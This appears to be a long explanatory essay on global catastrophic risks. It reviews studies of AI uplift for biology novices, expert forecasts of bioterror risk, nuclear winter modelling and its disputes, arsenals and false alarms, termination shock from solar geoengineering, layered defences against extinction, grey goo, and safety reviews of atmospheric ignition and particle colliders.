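AI models can now answer many questions about biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how well novices could solve a series of biology problems on a computer. Those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

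Solving problems on a screen is different from working in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models without the usual biological safety filters (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks representing stages in the production of a virus. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

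Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

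The trial offers only limited reassurance about what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to complete the whole process, so even the successful participants had not shown that they could make a virus on their own.

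The models have improved since then. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and found that bad advice accounted for some of their failures. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that models answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a whole design task.

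Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people using AI than about novices. A trained virologist can recognise a wrong answer and already knows how to work in a laboratory, so the novice trial provides little evidence about this danger. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the conversations.

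For its memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The experts' median estimate of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most respondents did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025.

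When the institute surveyed 77 forecasters for a later study, after o3 had matched the virologists, their median risk estimate was again 0.3%, rather than 1.5%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. They also expected AI to help the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial far more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 27% success rate for the AI group. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median risk estimate to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

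Safeguards also lower the forecasts substantially. In the first survey, the experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a large improvement in AI assistance might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That averages about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or roughly one person in 6,000 worldwide, which would be a disaster but nowhere near human extinction. The paper shows how AI could make ordinary biological attacks more likely, but it does not estimate how likely AI is to help somebody create a pathogen worse than any in nature.

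### "Extremely low" or 1 in 30?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie give human extinction from bioweapons as an example of a catastrophe with an "extremely low" probability. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. Ord's figure covers permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, but that cannot explain most of the gap between the two assessments.

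Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk of extinction from terrorism by extrapolating from past attacks. The chance that a chemical or biological attack kills more than x people is roughly x^(−0.5), which is about 1 in 70,000 for 5 billion deaths. They assume one attack a year and a one in ten chance that an attack on that scale leads to extinction, which gives a risk of about 1.4 in a million a year, or 1 in 7,000 over a century. A similar calculation for war gives about 1 in 20,000 a century. Their estimate for pandemics caused by dangerous research, whether through accidents or misuse, is between 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 600,000.

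Ord's figure is more than 200 times the highest of these. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%, close to Ord's 3.3%. The low numbers come from extrapolating the past, while the high ones come from people's judgement about future technology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their own models leave out the main source of future risk, the possibility that advanced weapons will become much easier to build.

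Thorstad found no argument in Ord's chapter that would support the estimate of 1 in 30. Ord describes laboratory escapes, the Soviet programme, Aum Shinrikyo and the falling cost of biotechnology. Sceptics accept most of these facts, but Thorstad argues that none of them shows that anyone could make a pathogen capable of permanently ending civilisation. He thinks such a high estimate needs unusually strong evidence. He says Millett and Snyder-Beattie also provide little credible support for their estimates, even though these are lower.

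He also doubts Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, arguing that nobody would expect even one existential catastrophe if Covid-19 happened 10,000 times. A reader replied that the comparison is wrong because some of 10,000 different natural pandemics might be far deadlier than Covid-19. The reader also argued that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century, and that amateur biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, which nobody could have direct evidence of yet.

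The reply about timing explains why past attacks cannot refute Ord, but it does not supply the missing argument for 1 in 30. The same uncertainty would be compatible with 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000, especially since vaccines and detection will improve as well. Thorstad is on firmer ground about the number than about the opinion of experts. He says most of them are deeply sceptical, but the support he offers comes from a small number of papers and panels. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, though, both experts and superforecasters rated biological risk as less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

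Thorstad wrote a year before the warning about mirror bacteria. Extrapolating from past epidemics or attacks would not have revealed that danger, which counts in favour of Ord's approach. But biologists noticed it at least a decade before anyone could build the organism, and some of the people best placed to build one decided not to. An estimate based only on what future biotechnology could do will be too high because it leaves out such foresight and restraint.

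## Could nuclear war or climate engineering do it, alone or combined with other shocks?

Thousands of nuclear weapons already exist, but their explosions alone could not kill everyone. In the largest war that Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues modelled in 2022, 4,400 bombs fall on cities in seven countries and directly kill 360 million people, about one in twenty people worldwide. Xia's team estimated that more than 5 billion people could then starve because smoke from the burning cities would block the sunlight that crops need.

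Scientists first modelled this effect in the early 1980s and called it nuclear winter. They have argued ever since, mostly about how much smoke would rise high enough to cause it.

### Fire, soot and height

A nuclear explosion starts fires with a flash of heat, which can ignite material kilometres away, and with a shock wave that wrecks buildings. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, distinguishes two kinds of large urban fire. In a conflagration, a front of flame moves across the city, often driven by wind. In a firestorm, many fires merge under one column of rising air that draws in wind from every side. A firestorm stays in one place but generally burns everything combustible inside it.

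The Hiroshima bomb started a firestorm that released perhaps ten times as much energy as the bomb itself. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter as much area, possibly because there was less to burn and hills shielded some districts from the flash. Two bombs of similar size can therefore produce very different amounts of smoke.

Soot, or black carbon, is the part of smoke that absorbs sunlight most strongly. The amount that ends up in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, is roughly

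soot aloft = fuel in the burnt area × share that burns × soot per tonne burnt × share that reaches the stratosphere.

Nobody knows any of these four numbers well. If each were half what a modeller had assumed, a forecast of 150 million tonnes of soot would fall to about 9 million. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1990 estimate that a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc would produce 20 to 290 million tonnes of soot.

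Rain washes most smoke out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the soot, and the warmed air carries it higher. Satellites tracked smoke from the Australian wildfires as it climbed from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of the particles from those fires reached the stratosphere, though the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate.

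Wildfires are an imperfect guide to burning cities. Soot made up only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke in the stratosphere, and smoke from a burning city would probably contain a higher share. But some models of nuclear war treat the smoke as pure soot, which makes the simulated smoke rise very fast and stay up longer.

### Cold, harvests and famine

Once soot shades the ground, the land cools quickly and less water evaporates, so less rain falls. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) cites modelling in which a war between the United States and Russia, even with smaller arsenals than in the 1980s, leaves the Earth at least as cold as it was in the coldest part of the last ice age.

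Xia's team put the changes in temperature, sunlight and rain into models of fisheries and four major crops. The table shows three of their six scenarios. The two smaller wars are between India and Pakistan.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Bombs on cities | Killed directly | Fall in crop calories | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
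| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

The last column depends on what people do as well as on the weather. Xia's team assumed that countries would stop exporting food, give people half the grain now fed to livestock, and share food within their borders so as to keep as many people as possible alive. Real governments might share food less effectively within their borders, or they might keep exporting some. If the whole world shared its food equally, households wasted none, and people ate all the crops now used as feed, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

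No such sharing could make up for a 90% loss of crops. But even in the worst scenario, roughly a fifth of humanity would still have food after two years, based on the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion that Xia's team used. Australia and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, in Australia's case because its spring wheat would be harmed little or even grow better in the cooler climate. Both would probably have to cope with refugees. A famine on this scale would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave far more people than the few thousand that a population might need to recover.

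Nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer, because soot would heat the stratosphere and speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. The deaths would continue for a century, because the exposure raises a person's risk for life. The famine would kill far more people, but ultraviolet light could also harm crops and sea life that survivors would need.

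### Why some scientists expect no nuclear winter

The modern dispute began with a study of a small nuclear war. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock and colleagues (2007) modelled 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on subtropical cities, with less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal. They found that this would cause significant cooling for years, because modern cities contain a lot of fuel and strong sunlight would lift the smoke high into the stratosphere.

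Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reached a different conclusion about the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below 12 km, where rain removed it. They found no nuclear winter, only a small effect on global temperature that faded within five years.

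When they instead started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 km, they got results similar to the earlier ones. The two groups therefore largely agree about how soot affects the climate once it is high enough, but they disagree about the fires.

Robock and colleagues objected that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had stopped the simulation too soon, and had left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's team ran further simulations with different amounts of fuel and defended the wind speed and the length of the simulation. They agreed that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. They also said they had overestimated soot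 by assuming that all the burnt fuel turned into it.

They accepted that the heat from condensation needed more research, and later work suggests it matters a great deal. To reach the stratosphere in the tropics, a rising column of dry smoke would have to be at least 60°C hotter than the surrounding air at a height of about 1 km. Simulated dry columns reach less than half that temperature difference, whereas moist ones do get to the stratosphere. But moisture can also wash soot out on the way up, which the National Academies call a major unknown.

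Ross notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories usually doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their judgement, because nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even without retaliation. But he also writes that the university scientists had political aims, and motives are not evidence about how concrete burns. The division also isn't complete. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that intense fires could affect the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies, while weak fires would have almost no effect.

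The Los Alamos result and the famous figure of 5 billion deaths concern different wars. Reisner and colleagues modelled 100 small bombs in South Asia, and Xia's figure for that war is 255 million people without food. Nobody at Los Alamos showed that thousands of larger bombs on American, Russian and European cities would leave the stratosphere clear of soot. Many American houses are wooden, so an argument about concrete may not apply to them. *COMBUST* (2025) maps the combustible material in buildings across the contiguous United States, the kind of data fire models have lacked.

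### What the newest studies add

The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided saying which group was right. It found the largest uncertainties in the fires and in how societies would respond.

It also questioned the size of the wars that scientists model. Its own large-war scenario has 2,000 warheads aimed at cities and other targets, while Xia's team modeled 4,400 on cities alone. If soot rises in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 on cities would produce about 68 million tonnes, or 34 million if half of them hit targets with little to burn instead. In Xia's model, an amount similar to the lower figure leaves about 2 billion people without food. So a more realistic war could still cause an unprecedented famine, provided that the assumptions about each fire are right.

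Cheung and colleagues simulated the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot, which could come from a limited war between the United States and Russia, using a Canadian climate model that had never been applied to nuclear war. More than two thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 km and disappeared within a year. The rest cooled the Earth for more than a decade, but with 12 million tonnes the world was about 0.4°C warmer than normal in the first northern summer, because air heated by the soot warmed the ground below. Doubling the soot more than tripled the cooling in years 6 to 15, from about 0.2°C to 0.6°C. The model represents the stratosphere crudely, so other teams need to check the finding of a warm summer.

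Researchers at the University of Exeter used a British climate model to simulate a small nuclear war in eastern Europe (*Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, 2026). In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, Russia by around 5°C and the United States by around 4°C, and the effects lasted about six years. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually fell on the Southern Hemisphere, where survivors of a larger war might hope to take refuge. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment of nuclear war in 2027.

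These studies make severe cooling after a large war plausible, but the amount of cooling depends on fires that nobody can test. None of the studies describes how the cooling would kill the last survivors.

### Arsenals and failures of control

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, puts the world total at about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The total was more than 70,000 in the 1980s and is still falling. But about 9,745 of the current warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Governments have deployed about 4,012 of these with their forces. SIPRI thinks 2,100 to 2,200 are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert.

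Arms control has weakened. New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the German broadcaster DW, it was the last international agreement capping the number of nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear states are modernising their arsenals.

A government can also start a nuclear war without meaning to. In November 1979, someone loaded a training exercise into the American warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. This design failure could have become a control failure if Petrov had trusted the system.

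Control of military forces failed several times on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Hours before the crew of the submarine B-59 argued over its torpedo, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered these actions, and each had to guess whether the other had.

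Both leaders had days to work out what was happening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who thought that with only 24 hours to decide they would have chosen a much riskier course. A long-range missile arrives in about half an hour. Leaders who plan to launch before enemy missiles land have only minutes to check a warning, so keeping weapons on high alert gives someone like Petrov less chance to question it.

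### Cooling the planet on purpose

Sulphate particles would also cool the Earth, but far less than the soot would. Aircraft would spray sulphur into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes already do this, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

Such particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years. This gives some protection against a design failure, because governments that cooled the planet too much or disrupted the rains could stop spraying and wait. But to maintain the cooling, somebody would have to keep spraying for as long as the extra carbon dioxide remains, which could be centuries.

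If the spraying stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. If the particles were masking 2°C of warming, much of it would return within a decade or two. At the recent rate of about a quarter of a degree per decade, 2°C of warming would take about 80 years. Farmers, forests and coastal cities would therefore have much less time to adjust.

A broken aircraft or a diplomatic quarrel would probably not cause this. The particles would stay in the air for months, giving governments time to make repairs, and any country able to take over would have a strong reason to do so. A lasting shock would require something that disabled every country capable of spraying.

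In 2013, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra examined a "double catastrophe" in which a war, pandemic or other disaster causes society to collapse while it is cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Nobody can keep up the spraying, so the planet warms rapidly when people have already lost their trade, governments and much of their technology. The researchers thought the worst plausible outcomes included human extinction, but they could not predict how the survivors would fare.

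Either disaster might be survivable alone, but the first removes the means of preventing the second. If the first were a nuclear war, its soot might at first cool the climate more than the missing sulphates would have. After struggling through several years of cold and learning to grow hardier crops, survivors could then face a climate growing hotter than it was before the war.

Cooling the planet may still reduce the overall risk, despite the danger of a double catastrophe. Suppose a programme runs for a century and each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collapse that would stop it. The chance of a stoppage is then about 9.5%. If the sudden warming that followed raised the survivors' chance of dying out from 1% to 5%, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of extinction over the century. The programme would reduce the overall risk if limiting climate change lowered it by more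 than that. Baum and his co-authors agree that the decision depends on this comparison, and they see the double catastrophe as another reason to cut emissions.

### How shocks combine

Most single disasters look survivable because people live in many places and can adapt. In a famine, people survive where there is still food, and a virus may not reach islands that close their ports early.

A combination of shocks can remove those exceptions. The island that escaped the virus might depend on imported fuel, and the country with food might be at war. The fossil record provides some support for this. During the worst known mass extinction, about 250 million years ago, the climate warmed while the oceans became more acidic and lost oxygen. The asteroid that helped kill the dinosaurs may have struck ecosystems already under strain from huge volcanic eruptions. But some of those stresses built up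 over thousands of years, and humans, unlike the species involved, can store grain.

Combining shocks does not always make things worse. If a war cut off travel, a new virus would spread more slowly. But a country struggling to feed itself after a nuclear war would be unable to deflect an asteroid.

Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues argued in 2024 that the way the world is connected adds to the danger from each hazard, for example by amplifying a shock or leaving people more vulnerable to it. They call these effects "systemic contributions" to risk.

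Xia's scenarios illustrate this well, although that was not their purpose. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people go without food if trade stops, but nobody has to starve in the scenario with the most generous sharing. The hazard is the same in both cases, but countries that ban food exports amplify it, and people who rely on imports are vulnerable. Studying only the soot would miss most of what determines the number of deaths.

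This is a persuasive account of global catastrophes, but it doesn't by itself show that extinction is likely. The connections that spread a crisis break down as the crisis gets worse, and many subsistence farmers depend on them very little. A chain of failures that empties every city may not reach people in a remote valley without another cause, such as a changed climate or an organism in the soil.

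### Three layers of defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg proposed a simple way to organise these possibilities in 2020. They describe three layers of defence against extinction:

- **Prevention** stops a catastrophe from starting. For nuclear war, it includes treaties and reliable warning systems.
- **Response** stops a catastrophe from becoming global, for example by ending a war after the first few explosions.
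- **Resilience** keeps some people alive through a global catastrophe and able to recover, for example with stored food.

Extinction happens only if all three fail:

P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails, given that prevention failed) × P(resilience fails, given that both failed).

Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk if the others stay the same. A society can therefore reduce the risk of extinction by storing food even if it does not know how to prevent a war.

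Suppose that, over a century, prevention has a 10% chance of failing, response a 20% chance and resilience a 1% chance. If the failures are independent, the risk of extinction is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000.

Now suppose the layers share a cause of failure. The century has a 90% chance of being fairly orderly and a 10% chance of being troubled, with hostile governments, little trade and weak institutions. All the numbers here are invented.

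| | Orderly century | Troubled century | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Response fails | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Resilience fails | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| All three fail | 0.004% | 1.97% | 0.2% |

Each layer has the same average chance of failing as before, but the risk of extinction is now 1 in 500, ten times higher. About 98% of that risk comes from the troubled century. If prevention has failed, the century is probably a troubled one, so the chance that response also fails rises from 20% to 42.5%. If both have failed, the chance that resilience fails rises from 1% to 4.7%.

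The formula still works here because it uses the probability that each layer fails after the earlier ones have failed. It would be a mistake to estimate each layer's probability of failure under normal conditions and multiply the results. That mistake is easy to make with nuclear war, because the hostility that starts a war also makes it harder to stop, and governments that have just fought one may not share their grain.

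Correlation also affects which defences are worth having. A plan to ship food around the world after a disaster depends on trade and diplomacy, which may already have collapsed. Food stored near the people who would eat it doesn't depend on either, so it may be more useful than a cheaper plan that works just as often in ordinary emergencies.

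## Why have nanotechnology and physics experiments fallen down the list?

In 2002, Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first among causes of sudden extinction and physics disasters eighth, but recent work on extinction gives both little space. Stored food would not help anyone if self-copying machines ate every living thing or a physics experiment destroyed the planet. But engineers have described nanotechnology that does not need self-copying machines, and physicists have compared their experiments with natural collisions.

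### Grey goo

Molecular manufacturing would use tiny machines to build objects molecule by molecule. The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. One tiny machine would take far too long to build anything large, so Drexler imagined machines that first built copies of themselves.

Suppose such a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and takes an hour to copy itself. After 100 doublings, or just over four days, the machines would weigh about a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth.

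Drexler warned that self-copying "bacteria" tougher than real ones could blow around like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He also warned that artificial plants might crowd out real ones and leave nothing edible. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes the warning and notes that people usually call this danger the "gray goo problem".

The four-day figure assumes that every machine always has material and energy within reach. In practice, machines in the middle of a swarm would run out of both, and the swarm would have to cross oceans. But a much slower spread could still be disastrous if nobody could stop it.

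### Factories that cannot run away

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (announced in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, 2004). They accepted that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. But according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), they argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe.

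Production can still grow exponentially without such machines. One factory can make the parts for a second, and the two can then make parts for two more. But a factory fixed to a bench depends on people for electricity, purified chemicals and instructions, and it stops if they cut off any of these. To become grey goo, it would need to move, find and process its own fuel and raw materials, and carry a complete set of its own plans. An engineer is unlikely to add all those abilities by mistake, and a manufacturer would have no use for them.

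Bostrom had already suggested other precautions for machines that do copy themselves. Engineers could keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. Errors would then be very unlikely to produce a machine better at surviving in the wild.

### Why misuse remained the larger worry

These precautions do not help against someone who deliberately builds a dangerous machine without them. Bostrom therefore worried more about misuse than accidents. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against one, which might have to work like an immune system for the whole planet. Until that defence existed, governments would have to keep the technology away from anyone who might misuse it. This could be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because the technology needs neither rare isotopes nor large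 plants that inspectors could easily find.

Defences against terrorists would not prevent a war between states. Bostrom cites an argument that molecular manufacturing would be less stable than nuclear weapons because each rival would have a strong reason to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to attack first. If factories could double an arsenal in days, for example, a small lead might quickly become decisive, so a country falling behind might not dare to wait. Bostrom adds that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it.

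Phoenix and Drexler's paper is therefore a good reason to worry less about an accident, but not about misuse. Worry about misuse has probably declined because nobody has built a molecular factory in the forty years since Drexler's book, while AI and genetic engineering have advanced quickly. The lack of a molecular factory is evidence about when the danger might arrive, but not about how bad it would be.

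### Could AI revive the concern?

If AI speeds up research, it could bring that date forward. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper lists nanotechnology, bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that could follow.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow much faster. At ten times the present pace, a technology that would otherwise be 50 years away would arrive in five. At that pace, only three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments would have less time to agree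 on controls, because negotiations and elections would not speed up.

However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up work that relies on reasoning or simulation more than work that needs slow or expensive experiments. Nanotechnology needs both kinds of work. A computer can simulate a molecular machine, but somebody still has to build the first one, with tools that may not exist yet. AI is a good reason to keep nanotechnology on the list, but it does not make a runaway accident more likely once the factories exist.

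### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists have had much longer to study the danger that worried the builders of the first atomic bomb. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought a chain reaction very unlikely.

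Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculations in 1946, a year after the first test. An ordinary fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it, and they applied the same principle to the air. Fusion would produce fast-moving nuclei, which would pass some of their energy to electrons. The electrons would give off X-rays, and most of the X-rays would escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists found that, at every temperature they considered, the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could replace it.

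The "safety factor" was the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, so at a factor of two the air would lose energy twice as fast as it gained it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the calculation used a value as high as the size of the nuclei suggested.

The safety factor was smaller at higher temperatures, and later bombs were much more powerful. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion reactions and found that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The air did not ignite in 1961 when the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first test.

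In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that a nuclear bomb could ignite the oceans only if seawater contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does. Even then, the bomb would have to release 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as much energy as the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba.

The best-known probability for this disaster seems to have no calculation behind it. In an interview published in 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report gives no probability and no basis for deriving one. A safety factor compares amounts of energy and is not a probability. When Kent contacted Bethe in 2000, Bethe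 suggested that Compton had invented the number "off the top of his head".

### Gold nuclei and the survival of the Moon

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, was built to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In July 1999, shortly before it was due to start, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned a possible danger in a letter to *Scientific American*. He called a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers reported the story. The laboratory's director then asked four physicists for a safety review. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that Wilczek was one of them.

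The four published their report in 1999 and revised it in 2000. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three dangers:

- **Black holes.** A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at least ten thousand billion billion times too weak.
- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision might start a change that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached.
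- **Strangelets.** These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain particles called strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei and might absorb them until it had consumed the whole planet.

Strangelets would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small pieces of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make them, and their charge were negative. Jaffe and colleagues considered each of these four conditions unlikely.

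They also used the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles that travel through space and hit one another, planets and stars. If a certain kind of collision could destroy a planet, cosmic rays should already have destroyed many. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, compared with about 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC, and none of them set off vacuum decay. Iron nuclei have also struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies that match an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues thought strangelets were more likely to form at those lower energies than at RHIC's.

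*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) identified a possible gap in the argument that colliders are safe because the Moon has survived cosmic rays. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost still, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break apart when it hit another nucleus. In a collider, two nuclei meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. The Moon's survival therefore might not rule out a danger at Brookhaven.

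Dar and colleagues looked at rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and the stars would later explode. But only a few stars in a typical galaxy explode every thousand years. From this, they calculated that the risk from running RHIC was at most about 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years.

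This limit also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before it could drift into a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this and said their case for safety rested mainly on physical theory, not on these limits.

### Kent's criticism

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that the limits were less reassuring than they looked. If the risk were as high as 2 in 100 million, the expected number of deaths among 6 billion people would be

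0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

Kent argued that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The weakest limit on the risk in the revised Brookhaven review was about 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths.

The original review had been more careless. It gave limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 and described them as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed this description after Kent criticised it, and added that they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiment based partly on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

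Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. If the yearly risk were at their upper limit of 2 in a billion, the chance of disaster over that time would be about 63%.

The Moon could also have survived by chance, which limits what its survival rules out. The Brookhaven limits correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's whole history. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving (e⁻¹, the probability of no events when one is expected).

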